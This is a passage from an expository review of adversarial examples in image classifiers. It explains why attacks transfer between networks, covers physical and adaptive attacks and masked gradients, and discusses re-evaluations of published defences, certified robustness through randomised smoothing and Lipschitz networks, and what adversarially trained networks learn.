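| 16/255 | – | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | – | 3.5% |

For the ordinary network, most successful attacks are bugs at a budget of one grey level, but almost none are at a budget of eight. The bugs still exist at the larger budget, since it allows every change the smaller one does. For nearly every image, Nakkiran found an attack within eight grey levels that didn't transfer. The table only shows which attacks PGD tends to find. Crawford and colleagues suggest that predictive patterns shape the loss more strongly during training, so an attack that follows gradients moves towards them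 once the budget is large enough.

The high shares for the adversarially trained network are misleading on their own because they count only successful attacks. At a budget of 5/255, attacks fooled this network on about 9% of the test images it had classified correctly, so bugs accounted for about 4% of all test images, compared with about 14% for the ordinary network. Adversarial training therefore protects against bugs and makes the learned patterns harder to manipulate, although both weaknesses return at larger budgets.

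An attack that isn't a bug by this measure may still fail to transfer. Only 0.2% of attacks on the ordinary network at a budget of 8/255 were bugs, but almost half of the ordinary attacks at that budget failed to transfer in Nakkiran's similar test. Many attacks must therefore move other networks towards a wrong answer without making them choose the target class. Crawford and colleagues describe bugs and predictive patterns as two ends of a continuous range.

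The measure also assumes that networks from different seeds learn the same predictive patterns. If one network learned a predictive pattern that the other four did not, an attack on that pattern would look like a bug. Conversely, all five networks have the same architecture, so a flaw in the architecture would look like a pattern in the data.

A second test doesn't need other networks. The networks were trained on randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured images, and learned to give the same answer for each version. If an attack uses the kind of patterns the network learned, its effect should survive these changes. Crawford and colleagues built ordinary and non-transferring attacks with a budget of 16/255, then applied the same random changes to the attacked images.

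| Attack | Still given the target class | Given the correct class again |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 95.1% | 4.5% |
| Nakkiran's version | 3.9% | 85.7% |

This large difference suggests that bugs occupy small regions, so a slight crop or rotation is enough to move an image out of them. But part of the difference may come from how Nakkiran's attack works. The attack strengthens the evidence for the correct class, so the attacked network may be more likely to return to that class than it would be with a naturally occurring bug.

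### Removing the bugs

If bugs occupy small regions, a training method that produces a smoother loss should remove many of them. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights at which the loss stays low even after the worst small change to the weights:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|e\|\le\rho}L(w+e,x,y)\Big].$$

SAM resembles adversarial training, except that its inner problem changes the weights $w$ instead of the image. Networks trained with SAM are somewhat more robust to very small attacks. Earlier researchers suggested that SAM, like adversarial training, makes a network use more robust patterns.

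Crawford and colleagues found a different explanation, which is that SAM removed bugs but did not make the predictive patterns harder to manipulate. SAM reduced the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8% at a budget of 1/255, and accuracy under attack rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. To test the predictive patterns, they built attacks from the gradients of the four other networks and measured the smallest change that fooled the network being tested. This took about 3.3 grey levels on average with or without SAM, compared with 13 for an adversarially trained network.

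At a budget of 5/255, the network trained with SAM classified 0.7% of attacked images correctly, the same as the ordinary network. This supports Ilyas and colleagues' thesis, because a defence that removes most bugs can still leave a network almost completely vulnerable.

The drop in bugs could also come from SAM making networks from different seeds more alike. More of the attacks on one network would then affect the others, so fewer would count as bugs even if the attacks hadn't changed. The unchanged figure of 3.3 grey levels is therefore stronger evidence than the shares in the table.

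Crawford and colleagues also used their measure to find out why ordinary training on the robust dataset of Ilyas and colleagues gives much less robustness than adversarial training. At a budget of 8/255, the network trained on the robust dataset classified 2.0% of attacked images correctly, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. One possible reason is that the dataset removes fragile patterns but doesn't protect against bugs.

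The bug shares don't support this. At 8/255, only 9.6% of the successful attacks on the network trained on the robust dataset were bugs, and most used patterns that the other networks shared, so the fragile patterns had come back. When Crawford and colleagues used this network to build another "robust" dataset, the images still looked like the random pictures they had started from, as they do when an ordinary network is used. Their explanation is that a robust pattern is partly made up of fragile ones, and ordinary training can pick out the fragile parts. This fits Springer and colleagues' evidence that many fragile patterns are small parts of visible things.

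### Changes to inputs and to internal representations

An attacker with access to a network's internals could change the output of one of its layers instead of changing the image. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that such attacks generally don't transfer, even between networks that behave identically.

Suppose a network turns an image $x$ into a list of $H$ numbers $\phi(x)$ and computes the score $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$. A second network stores the same information in rotated form. It computes $\tilde\phi(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, where $Q$ is a rotation, and has weights $\tilde w=Q^\top w$. The rotations cancel, so

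$$\tilde w\cdot\tilde\phi(x)=w\cdot QQ^{-1}\phi(x)=w\cdot\phi(x).$$

The two networks give the same score for every image, so any change to an image affects both equally.

Now suppose the attacker adds $\delta$ to the internal list. The first network's score changes by $w\cdot\delta$, and the second's by $\tilde w\cdot\delta=w\cdot Q\delta$. With a budget of $\epsilon$ in the $L_2$ norm, the best attack on the first network is $\delta=\epsilon w/\|w\|$. The effect on the second network, as a fraction of the effect on the first, is then

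$$R=\frac{w\cdot Qw}{\|w\|^2},$$

which is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $Qw$.

If the rotation is random, $Qw$ points in a random direction, and $R$ behaves like one coordinate of a random point on a sphere of radius 1. The squares of the $H$ coordinates add up to 1, so the average of $R^2$ is $1/H$. The average size of $R$ is about

$$\mathbb{E}|R|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}},$$

or 0.035 for 512 dimensions. The second network feels only about 3.5% of the effect, and half the time the effect is in the wrong direction. The probability that $|R|$ is at least $t$ is at most $2e^{-(H-1)t^2/2}$, so the chance of even a fifth of the effect carrying over is less than one in ten thousand.

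Real networks differ by more than a random rotation, so Gupta and colleagues also trained ten ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. They took 20 images of one class and looked for a single perturbation that would make a network assign all 20 to a chosen wrong class. They built the perturbation using one, three, five or seven of the networks, and added it to the images or to the output of layer 1, 5, 7 or 9.

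Image perturbations worked about as well on new networks as on the networks they were built on, or slightly less well. Perturbations of the layers usually failed on new networks, even when Gupta and colleagues had built them on several networks together. Perturbations of layer 1 sometimes worked, perhaps because networks differ less in their first layers.

The budgets in this test were unusually large, from 0.25 to 1.0 in the $L_\infty$ norm. If colour values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest is eight times the usual budget, and the largest would let the attacker replace the image completely. If the researchers first rescaled the images to unit variance, as many do, 0.25 would still be about 16 grey levels. The image perturbations may therefore have contained visible traces of the target class, so their success does little to explain why invisible perturbations transfer. The failure of the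 layer perturbations is more informative, because a larger budget made those attacks stronger on the attacked network without helping them transfer.

Gupta and colleagues report a similar difference in language models, where attacks on internal representations transferred when the models' representations were closely aligned.

For changes to images, this is the same argument from rotations that Stevinson and colleagues made about superposition. It assumes two networks that compute the same function for every image. Real networks agree on most natural images, but the argument doesn't explain why they should also agree on images that an attacker has altered. Nakkiran's perturbations also change images but don't transfer, so changing the input isn't enough by itself to make an attack transfer.

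### Sixty deepfake detectors

Most studies of transfer compare networks that differ in several ways at once. To separate the effects of these differences, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira trained 60 networks to tell real faces from manipulated or generated ones in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026). They used every combination of six architectures, five sets of training images and two kinds of pretraining (earlier training on another task, here either ImageNet classification or face recognition).

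They attacked 2,000 fake images using each detector in turn, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and tested the results on the other 59 detectors. One attack was a version of AutoAttack. The other computed each step from copies of the image that it had randomly rotated, shifted, rescaled and covered with slight noise, so the perturbation had to work on all of them. Both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time on the detector they were computed on. On the other detectors, success rates averaged 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for the second attack.

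The table shows how many percentage points transfer increased when two detectors had a property in common, with their other measured properties matched.

| Shared property | AutoAttack | Attack built to survive transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Same pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Same training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Same broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

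For the second attack, which had to survive transformations, the pretraining and training data mattered most. This fits the test by Crawford and colleagues, in which random changes to the image undid most of the bugs but few of the ordinary attacks. An attack that has to work on every transformed copy can't rely on bugs, so it should depend more on patterns that detectors learn from the same data. But the second attack also aimed to go some way past the decision boundary, which by itself helps transfer, as it did in the MNIST experiment.

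The large effect of a shared architecture under AutoAttack is harder to explain with patterns in the data alone. Some weaknesses may come from a network's design, but two detectors with the same architecture and pretraining probably started from the same pretrained weights, and they may have inherited a weakness from those weights. Mamede and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they couldn't measure how much attacks transfer between two runs that differ only in the random seed.

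A target can also be seriously vulnerable when the average success rate of attacks on it is low. For each image and target, Mamede and colleagues picked the most effective attack among those made using detectors that had a different architecture from the target and hadn't trained on all of the target's fake images. On average, at least one of these attacks fooled the target on 64.5% of images. A real attacker wouldn't know in advance which attack to choose, but the result shows that attacks made using different detectors exploit different weaknesses in the same target.

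### Which predictions held

The theories that rely on random weights, including that of Melamed and colleagues, predict that attacks will not transfer. This is true of Nakkiran's attacks but not of ordinary ones. Overfitting to a particular training set is also an incomplete explanation, because attacks transferred between MNIST networks that were trained on different digits.

The linear view explains transfer better when the weights are trained. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so a perturbation that lines up with the weights of one also works on the others. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) still links transfer to this kind of alignment. This account fits the finding that FGSM transfers better than the same attack with ten steps, since a single step can't adapt to the fine details of one network.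 But it depends on trained networks having similar weights, and the most obvious reason for that similarity is the data they were trained on.

Explanations based on high dimension don't clearly predict whether attacks carry over. A theorem that every classifier has a mistake close to most images doesn't imply that two classifiers make the same mistake in the same place. The view that each class fills most of the input space doesn't imply this either, because two networks could each have a "cat" region close to every picture without the regions overlapping there.

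Some of the theories about data and training methods predict more transfer than experiments find. In the settings that Schmidt and colleagues and Frei and colleagues analysed, one perturbation works on every network trained on the same data. But ordinary targeted attacks transferred only about half the time between ResNet18 networks that differed only in their random seed, and much less often between architectures.

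The view that networks use predictive patterns invisible to people has predicted experimental results best. It predicts that a new network trained on attacks that transfer should learn something about the true classes, and that one trained on attacks that don't transfer should learn little or nothing. Both predictions held in experiments by Nakkiran and by Crawford and colleagues. The view also predicts more transfer between networks trained on the same data, which Mamede and colleagues found. But it doesn't explain the bugs, or why AutoAttack transferred so much better between detectors with the same architecture.

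Superposition predicts that attacks transfer when two networks arrange their features in the same way, and this held in the toy models. Stevinson and colleagues also compared the class directions of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. The pattern of overlaps between classes had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.99 between networks, depending on the width of the final layer, and similar classes such as cats and dogs tended to lie close together. Attacks should therefore transfer well between these networks. But if the training data determine the arrangement, attacks should also transfer if predictive patterns are the cause of adversarial examples, so transfer between seeds doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

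## Whether a failed attack means a robust model

An attack that fails to transfer may still fool the network it first targeted. An attack aimed directly at a model can also fail because cropping, compression or a camera spoils the perturbation, because the model gives the attacker no usable gradient, or because the attacker didn't search hard enough. It can also fail because no adversarial example exists within the budget, and the model is robust at that image only in this last case.

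### Perturbations that a change of view spoils

Moving cameras briefly seemed to make adversarial examples harmless. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) altered photographs of stop signs to fool YOLO, a detector that finds and labels objects in a scene. They printed the altered signs and photographed the prints from two distances. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 29% of the signs altered by an iterative attack and 65% of the unaltered signs. At 1.5 metres, it detected 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones. They concluded that a car driving towards such a sign would recognise it most of the time, because each perturbation works only over a narrow range of distances.

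The figures for 1.5 metres are weak evidence for this. YOLO missed nearly three quarters of the unaltered signs at that distance, so an attack could cause few additional misses. A one-step attack that Lu and colleagues built on a separate traffic-sign classifier became more effective against YOLO with distance. YOLO detected 47% of the signs altered by this attack at 0.5 metres but only 7% at 1.5 metres, compared with 67% and 30% of the unaltered signs. They thought this was because the attack's pattern was coarser and so easier to see from farther away.

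They also asked whether anyone could build a perturbation that works under most viewing conditions. In the same month, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that it was possible. Instead of attacking one picture, they looked for a pattern $x'$ that does well on average over a whole range $T$ of viewing conditions:

$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_t\mid t(x'))\big],$$

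where $t(x')$ is the pattern as the camera would see it under condition $t$, and $y_t$ is the wrong class that the attacker wants. A second term keeps the change small. They 3D-printed a turtle with such a pattern on its surface and took 100 photographs of it from many angles. An ImageNet classifier called it a rifle in 82 of them, gave another wrong answer in 16 and was right in 2. It had recognised an unaltered print every time. A printed baseball fooled it less often, with 59 photographs classified as espresso and 10 classified correctly.

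An attack that has to work from a wider range of views needs a larger perturbation. Lu, Sibai and Fabry, three of the researchers who had dismissed the threat, found the same with detectors. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), they fooled a detector on a single image with a tiny change, but needed large, obvious changes to fool it throughout a video. They also stuck three printed patterns onto a real stop sign. Two fooled the detector only occasionally, and the most extreme one worked better. Limiting perturbations to changes too small to notice may therefore rule out attacks that work from every angle, at least on detectors.

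So when a new angle defeats an attack, we learn that that perturbation was fragile. The decision boundary is still just as close to the original image. Crawford and colleagues found that random crops undo adversarial bugs but few ordinary attacks. This also fits, since both kinds had fooled the same network.

Some researchers use this fragility to detect attacks. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, slid a small mask across each CIFAR-10 image and measured how uncertain the network became at each position. With $p_{ij}$ as the probability of class $j$ when the mask is at position $i$, their score is

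$$H=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(-\sum_j p_{ij}\log_2 p_{ij}\Big).$$

The score is near zero if the network stays confident wherever the mask is. Adversarial images scored higher on average. With a mask of 7 by 7 pixels, the detector distinguished clean from attacked images with 96% accuracy for JSMA, an attack that changes only a few pixels, and 90% for DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that works. Accuracy was 76% for PGD and 62.5% for BIM, a similar iterative attack. Guessing would give 50%, because half the images were clean. The precision and recall for BIM imply that the detector also flagged 56 of the 100 clean images as attacked.

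The difference probably arises because DeepFool stops just past the boundary, while PGD keeps raising the loss and ends up well inside the wrong class. The accuracies are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best threshold separately for each attack. More importantly, none of the attacks was designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knew about the mask could average over its positions when computing the attack, as Athalye and colleagues did with camera angles.

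Some recent physical attacks use plainly visible changes. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) describes how Sara Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger automatic braking. The system estimates depth by comparing pictures from two cameras, and repeated patterns disrupt the comparison. Fences and other regularly spaced objects can have the same effect without an attacker. Because the pattern is visible and the target isn't an image classifier, this is a different weakness from the one the theories are meant to explain. But it shows that viewing a real scene through a camera doesn't by itself protect a system from attack.

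### Masked gradients

A model has masked gradients if its gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples exist nearby. This can happen through rounding alone. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x L=p_j\,\big(\nabla_x z_j-\nabla_x z_y\big),$$

where $y$ is the correct class, $j$ the other one, and $p_j$ the probability that the network gives to $j$. If the correct logit leads by 2, then $p_j$ is about 0.12 and the gradient is useful. Now multiply both logits by 100. The lead becomes 200 and $p_j$ falls to about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero, and the gradient is exactly zero for every colour value. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so it could cope with a very small gradient, but zero has no sign and the attack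 doesn't move.

Multiplying the logits by 100 doesn't move the boundary, which is where $z_j=z_y$. The network therefore classifies every image as before and has the same adversarial examples. An attacker can find them again by dividing the logits by 100 or by using a loss that doesn't depend on their scale, as one of the attacks in AutoAttack does.

Most masking comes from the design of a defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. For some of the seven, the table compares the accuracy under attack that the inventors reported with the accuracy under the new attacks.

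| Defence | What blocked the gradient | Inventors' figure | After re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | Output that jumps in steps | 50% | 0% |
| The same with adversarial training | Output that jumps in steps | 80% | 30% |
| Cropping, compressing or rebuilding the image, ImageNet | Steps and randomness | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
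| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | A very long chain of calculations | 46% | 9% |

Several of these defences were based on theories of why adversarial examples exist. Thermometer encoding, for example, was meant to make networks less linear. It replaces each colour value with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The string stays the same until the value crosses a threshold, so the gradient is zero or undefined. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of these steps to calculate the gradient, and found that the defended network was as fragile as the undefended one. The defence had mostly hidden the gradient, so its failure is only weak evidence about whether linearity causes adversarial examples.

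PixelDefend uses a generative network to move each image back towards the data manifold. Its failure is further evidence that a defence can't rely on adversarial examples lying off the manifold, though the network only approximates the manifold. People easily mistake a fragile perturbation for a robust model, as the case of cropping and compression shows. In December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry described cropping and compression as quite effective at removing adversarial patterns. Two months later, attacks that accounted for the processing had reduced accuracy to zero.

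Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of masking. Each is a result that would be impossible, or at least very unlikely, if the attack were working properly:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, although a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images, although it could replace the whole picture.
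- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

Thermometer encoding with adversarial training showed the second sign. Its inventors measured 80% accuracy under their white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples transferred from another network. Researchers then began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues warned against this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), because the signs don't cover every kind of masking, particularly in networks that inject random noise.

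By 2020, nearly all new defences came with results for an adaptive attack, which is one designed for that particular defence, but a defence could withstand such an attack without being robust. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, selected 13 defences from three leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of them all. Most turned out to be no more robust than an undefended or baseline model. One of them, k-Winners-Take-All, was designed to mask gradients. It keeps the $k$ largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a slight change to the image can switch many units on or off and change the output abruptly.

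The 13 evaluations had other faults besides masking. Some inventors tested their defence with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting it. Others chose a loss that didn't measure the attack's success, so even maximizing it perfectly could have missed an adversarial example. The new attacks were mostly simpler than the originals, but no single one would have worked on every defence. Tramèr and colleagues therefore argued that nobody can fully automate this kind of testing.

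### Searches that were too weak

A recent example is the defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024). Its network takes as input several copies of each image, at resolutions from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4 pixels, with random noise and small shifts. It also takes a prediction from many of its layers instead of only the last one. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, the predictions from the intermediate layers are still mostly "dog". A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' predictions so that a few very confident layers can't determine the answer.

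They reported that, without adversarial training, the network had about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. With some adversarial training, the figures rose to 78% and 51%, which would have been records. Another reason to believe in the defence was that perturbations made for this network often looked like the target class, as they do for adversarially trained networks.

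Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained models with the defence's published code and attacked them in increasingly thorough ways. These models were slightly less robust than the original ones. Each row of the table uses the same models and the same budget.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
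| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result from two teams' attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

CrossMax and the random noise had masked the gradients, but part of the drop came from searching longer. None of the techniques was new. The AutoAttack row also shows why RobustBench excludes models with random components.

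The first version of the re-evaluation also had a mistake, which made the accuracy fall almost to zero. Fort (2025) identified it in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the budget from the previous round's result instead of the original image, so the changes could reach 160/255. The table gives the corrected figures.

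With the budget enforced, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the model. This doesn't contradict the 13.6%, because the models differ, and a better attack might lower Fort's figure too. Zhang and colleagues also used only 100 test images, so their figures could be off by several percentage points. Both sides agree that the defence keeps some robustness, but it is clearly much less robust than its AutoAttack results suggested.

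Fort also objected that some successful attacks on this model may not be adversarial examples. When he showed a lecture audience two attacked pictures and a short list of classes, most people agreed with the model that the altered house was a road and the altered sea was a mountain. This is too little evidence to correct the figures, since he had chosen both pictures and the audience had few options. Only some of the perturbations that Zhang and colleagues found were interpretable, but their result shows that interpretable perturbations don't prove that a network is robust, even though robust networks usually have them.

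An attack can be tested on a problem with a known answer. Zhang and colleagues retrained the last layer of a defended network to guarantee that every test image had an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original evaluation's attack. It found one for only 60% of the images. This test can expose a weak attack before anyone builds a better one.

An attack's intermediate steps may also be informative. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of PGD on small networks for Fashion-MNIST. Two of the networks were adversarially trained, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The network trained with the 0.1 budget misclassified some images only after many steps, so a shorter attack would have counted them as robust.

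Durgule also concluded that the rise in loss during an attack is a poor guide to robustness, because the two networks had similar loss curves but robust accuracies nearly 60 percentage points apart. However, the loss curves are for a budget of 0.1, where the accuracies were also similar (73.0% and 75.3%). The large gap appears only at 0.2, where they were 8.4% and 68.2%. The figures better support the simpler conclusion that a failed attack at one budget does not show whether a network is robust at a larger one.

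An attack's success rate also depends on which images are attacked. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) gave wrong labels to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, choosing images that seemed to lie close to a decision boundary. They then trained a ResNet-18 adversarially and attacked the images whose wrong labels it had learned. With a budget of 8/255, PGD moved 91.1% of these back to their true class, while ordinary attacks on correctly classified images succeeded 36.8% of the time.

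Robust accuracy is an average, so it can hide very weak points. But the planted images are an extreme case, because they still look like their true class and the network had to memorise an exception for each one, much as Nakkiran's network did with mislabelled squares. Unsurprisingly, a small change undoes such an exception, so the 91.1% is not an estimate for ordinary photographs.

### Proofs that no adversarial example exists

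However long an attack runs, its failure can't prove that there was nothing to find. A certificate can. It gives a certified radius, a distance within which no perturbation changes the classifier's answer. The most widely used method for large networks is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee. It turns any classifier $f$ into a smoothed classifier $g$, which returns the class that $f$ gives most often when random noise is added to the image:

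$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose that the noise level $\sigma$ is 0.5 and that $f$ calls 99% of the noisy copies of an image "cat". An attacker who changes the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. To find out how much damage this can do, Cohen and colleagues looked for the worst possible $f$ that still calls 99% of the original copies "cat". Its 1% of mistakes should be in the places that gain the most copies from the move, and those are the places farthest along the direction of $\delta$. The worst $f$ therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. After the move, the share of copies that it still calls "cat" is

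$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $p_A$ is the original share, here 0.99, and $\Phi$ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. For a change of length 0.5 this is 91%, and for a change of length 1 it is 63%. It reaches one half at a length of $0.5\times2.33=1.16$. Below that length, "cat" stays the most common answer for every possible $f$, so $g$ can't change its answer.

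With more than two classes, the runner-up's share $p_B$ can rise at most to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. The first class stays ahead as long as the change is shorter than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

For $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, this is again about 1.16.

The guarantee is for $g$, and $f$ may still have an adversarial example right next to the image. On CIFAR-10, noise of this strength has a typical length of about 28, so a small region of mistakes beside the image hardly affects the vote. The certificate also depends on the norm. On CIFAR-10, an $L_2$ radius of 1.16 covers every $L_\infty$ change of up to about 5/255. On an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it covers less than 1/255, because the picture has many more colour values and changing all of them by the same amount gives a much greater $L_2$ length.

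Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates a lower bound on it from many noisy copies, which leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong. The number of copies also limits the radius. With 100,000 copies, even if they all get the same answer, the method can certify a radius of at most about $3.8\sigma$ with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error. A missing certificate doesn't mean an adversarial example exists. The share of images that a model classifies correctly with a certificate is therefore a lower bound on its robust accuracy, and the share it still classifies correctly under an attack is an upper bound.

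More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' 2019 results on ImageNet, where ordinary networks at the time classified about three quarters of the images correctly. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Noise level | Certified $L_2$ radius | Correct without an attack | Correct with a certificate | Correct answers that had a certificate |
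|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 57% | 19% | 33% |
| 1 | 3 | 44% | 12% | 27% |

A change of length 0.5 spread evenly over the whole image alters each colour value by only a third of a grey level, so even the guarantee in the first row covers only small changes by the standards of the usual $L_\infty$ attacks.

Smoothing is also slow because each certificate requires many passes through the network. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation based on a local linear approximation of the network. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and certification that is almost ten times as fast.

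Another approach avoids noise by limiting the network's Lipschitz constant $K$, so that reaching the boundary takes a change at least as long as the score divided by $K$. This certificate has no chance of error, but $K$ is hard to bound well. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid bound that is often far too large. Ten layers that can each double a distance give a bound of 1,024, although there may be no change that all ten would double. The bound is much tighter if each layer preserves distances exactly, as a rotation does.

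Such restrictions reduce accuracy. Earlier networks of this kind had trouble fitting even CIFAR-100 and did much worse on ImageNet, and most had no more than 32 million parameters. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, found a way to keep the layers distance-preserving during training with less computation. They also proved that a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if it just shifts its input, with or without flipping the sign, and so replaced convolutions with simple shifts of the image features. These changes let them train networks with one to two billion parameters.

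LipNeXt improved on the clean and certified accuracy of earlier Lipschitz-based networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, with a gain in certified accuracy of up to 8% on ImageNet at an $L_2$ radius of 1. So some of the accuracy loss in earlier certified networks came from their size and training, not from the guarantee itself. The gains had not levelled off at the largest sizes Hu and colleagues tried, which fits Bubeck and Sellke's argument that a network needs many more parameters to be smooth than to be accurate.

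## What robust networks and human viewers show

Adversarial training has made networks less vulnerable to adversarial examples, but not immune. The networks it produces show what changes inside a classifier as it becomes more robust, and human vision suggests how much more robust a classifier could become.

### What adversarial training changes

The gradients of robust networks follow the edges of objects. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*. They made a black-and-white map of where a photograph changes sharply and another of where the network's gradient does, then scored how well the two maps matched. They tested 38 image classifiers and vision-language models, using a few unlabelled photographs and one gradient for each. When they compared two models of the same kind, the one with the higher score was also more robust under attack 83.7% of the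 time, where guessing would give 50%. Scrambling the positions of the gradient's values, while keeping the values themselves, made the rankings much less accurate, so the location of a network's sensitivity is informative about its robustness.

A robust classifier can also be used to generate images. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) ran a targeted PGD attack on a robust network, allowing changes large enough to replace the original picture. The result looked like an object of the target class, whereas the same steps on an ordinary network produce something like static.

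The images that Salvatore and colleagues generated from static are a harder test, because each had to reach 90% confidence, and robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about photographs they classify correctly. With a CIFAR-10 network of 43.2% robust accuracy, none of the ten classes gave a recognisable picture. Dogs and horses were recognisable at 60.0%, and deer were too at 71.1%. Even the most robust of these networks was therefore highly confident about many images that look like noise to a person. On ImageNet, the better samples showed textures and parts of objects.

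A classifier that can generate recognisable pictures isn't necessarily robust. *solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby*, a post about Fort and Lakshminarayanan's multi-resolution defence, describes turning the defended classifiers into image generators. Stronger attacks later removed most of the defence's apparent robustness.

Robust networks also seem to depend less on texture. Zhang and Zhu (*Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2019) tested networks on pictures with altered textures and on pictures cut into patches and shuffled, which keeps the texture but destroys the shape. They concluded that adversarial training makes a network rely more on shape.

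In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues added noise to photographs at one level of detail at a time and recorded which levels disrupted recognition. The 14 people they tested depended on a band of detail one octave wide, meaning that the finest detail in the band is twice as fine as the coarsest. The band for neural networks was two to four times as wide, and adversarial training widened it further. So a robust network doesn't simply stop using fine patterns and keep the detail people use. Adversarial training also makes networks worse at recognising objects in fog. Fog mainly removes broad contrasts, which suggests that robust networks depend more on coarse detail than ordinary networks do.

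### The best robust accuracies

The top network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 73.71% on CIFAR-10 with the usual budget of 8/255. The network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.0% on the same leaderboard. The best score reached 65.9% in 2020 and 71.1% in 2023. The current leader dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. Another entry scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack lowers its accuracy to 73.10%.

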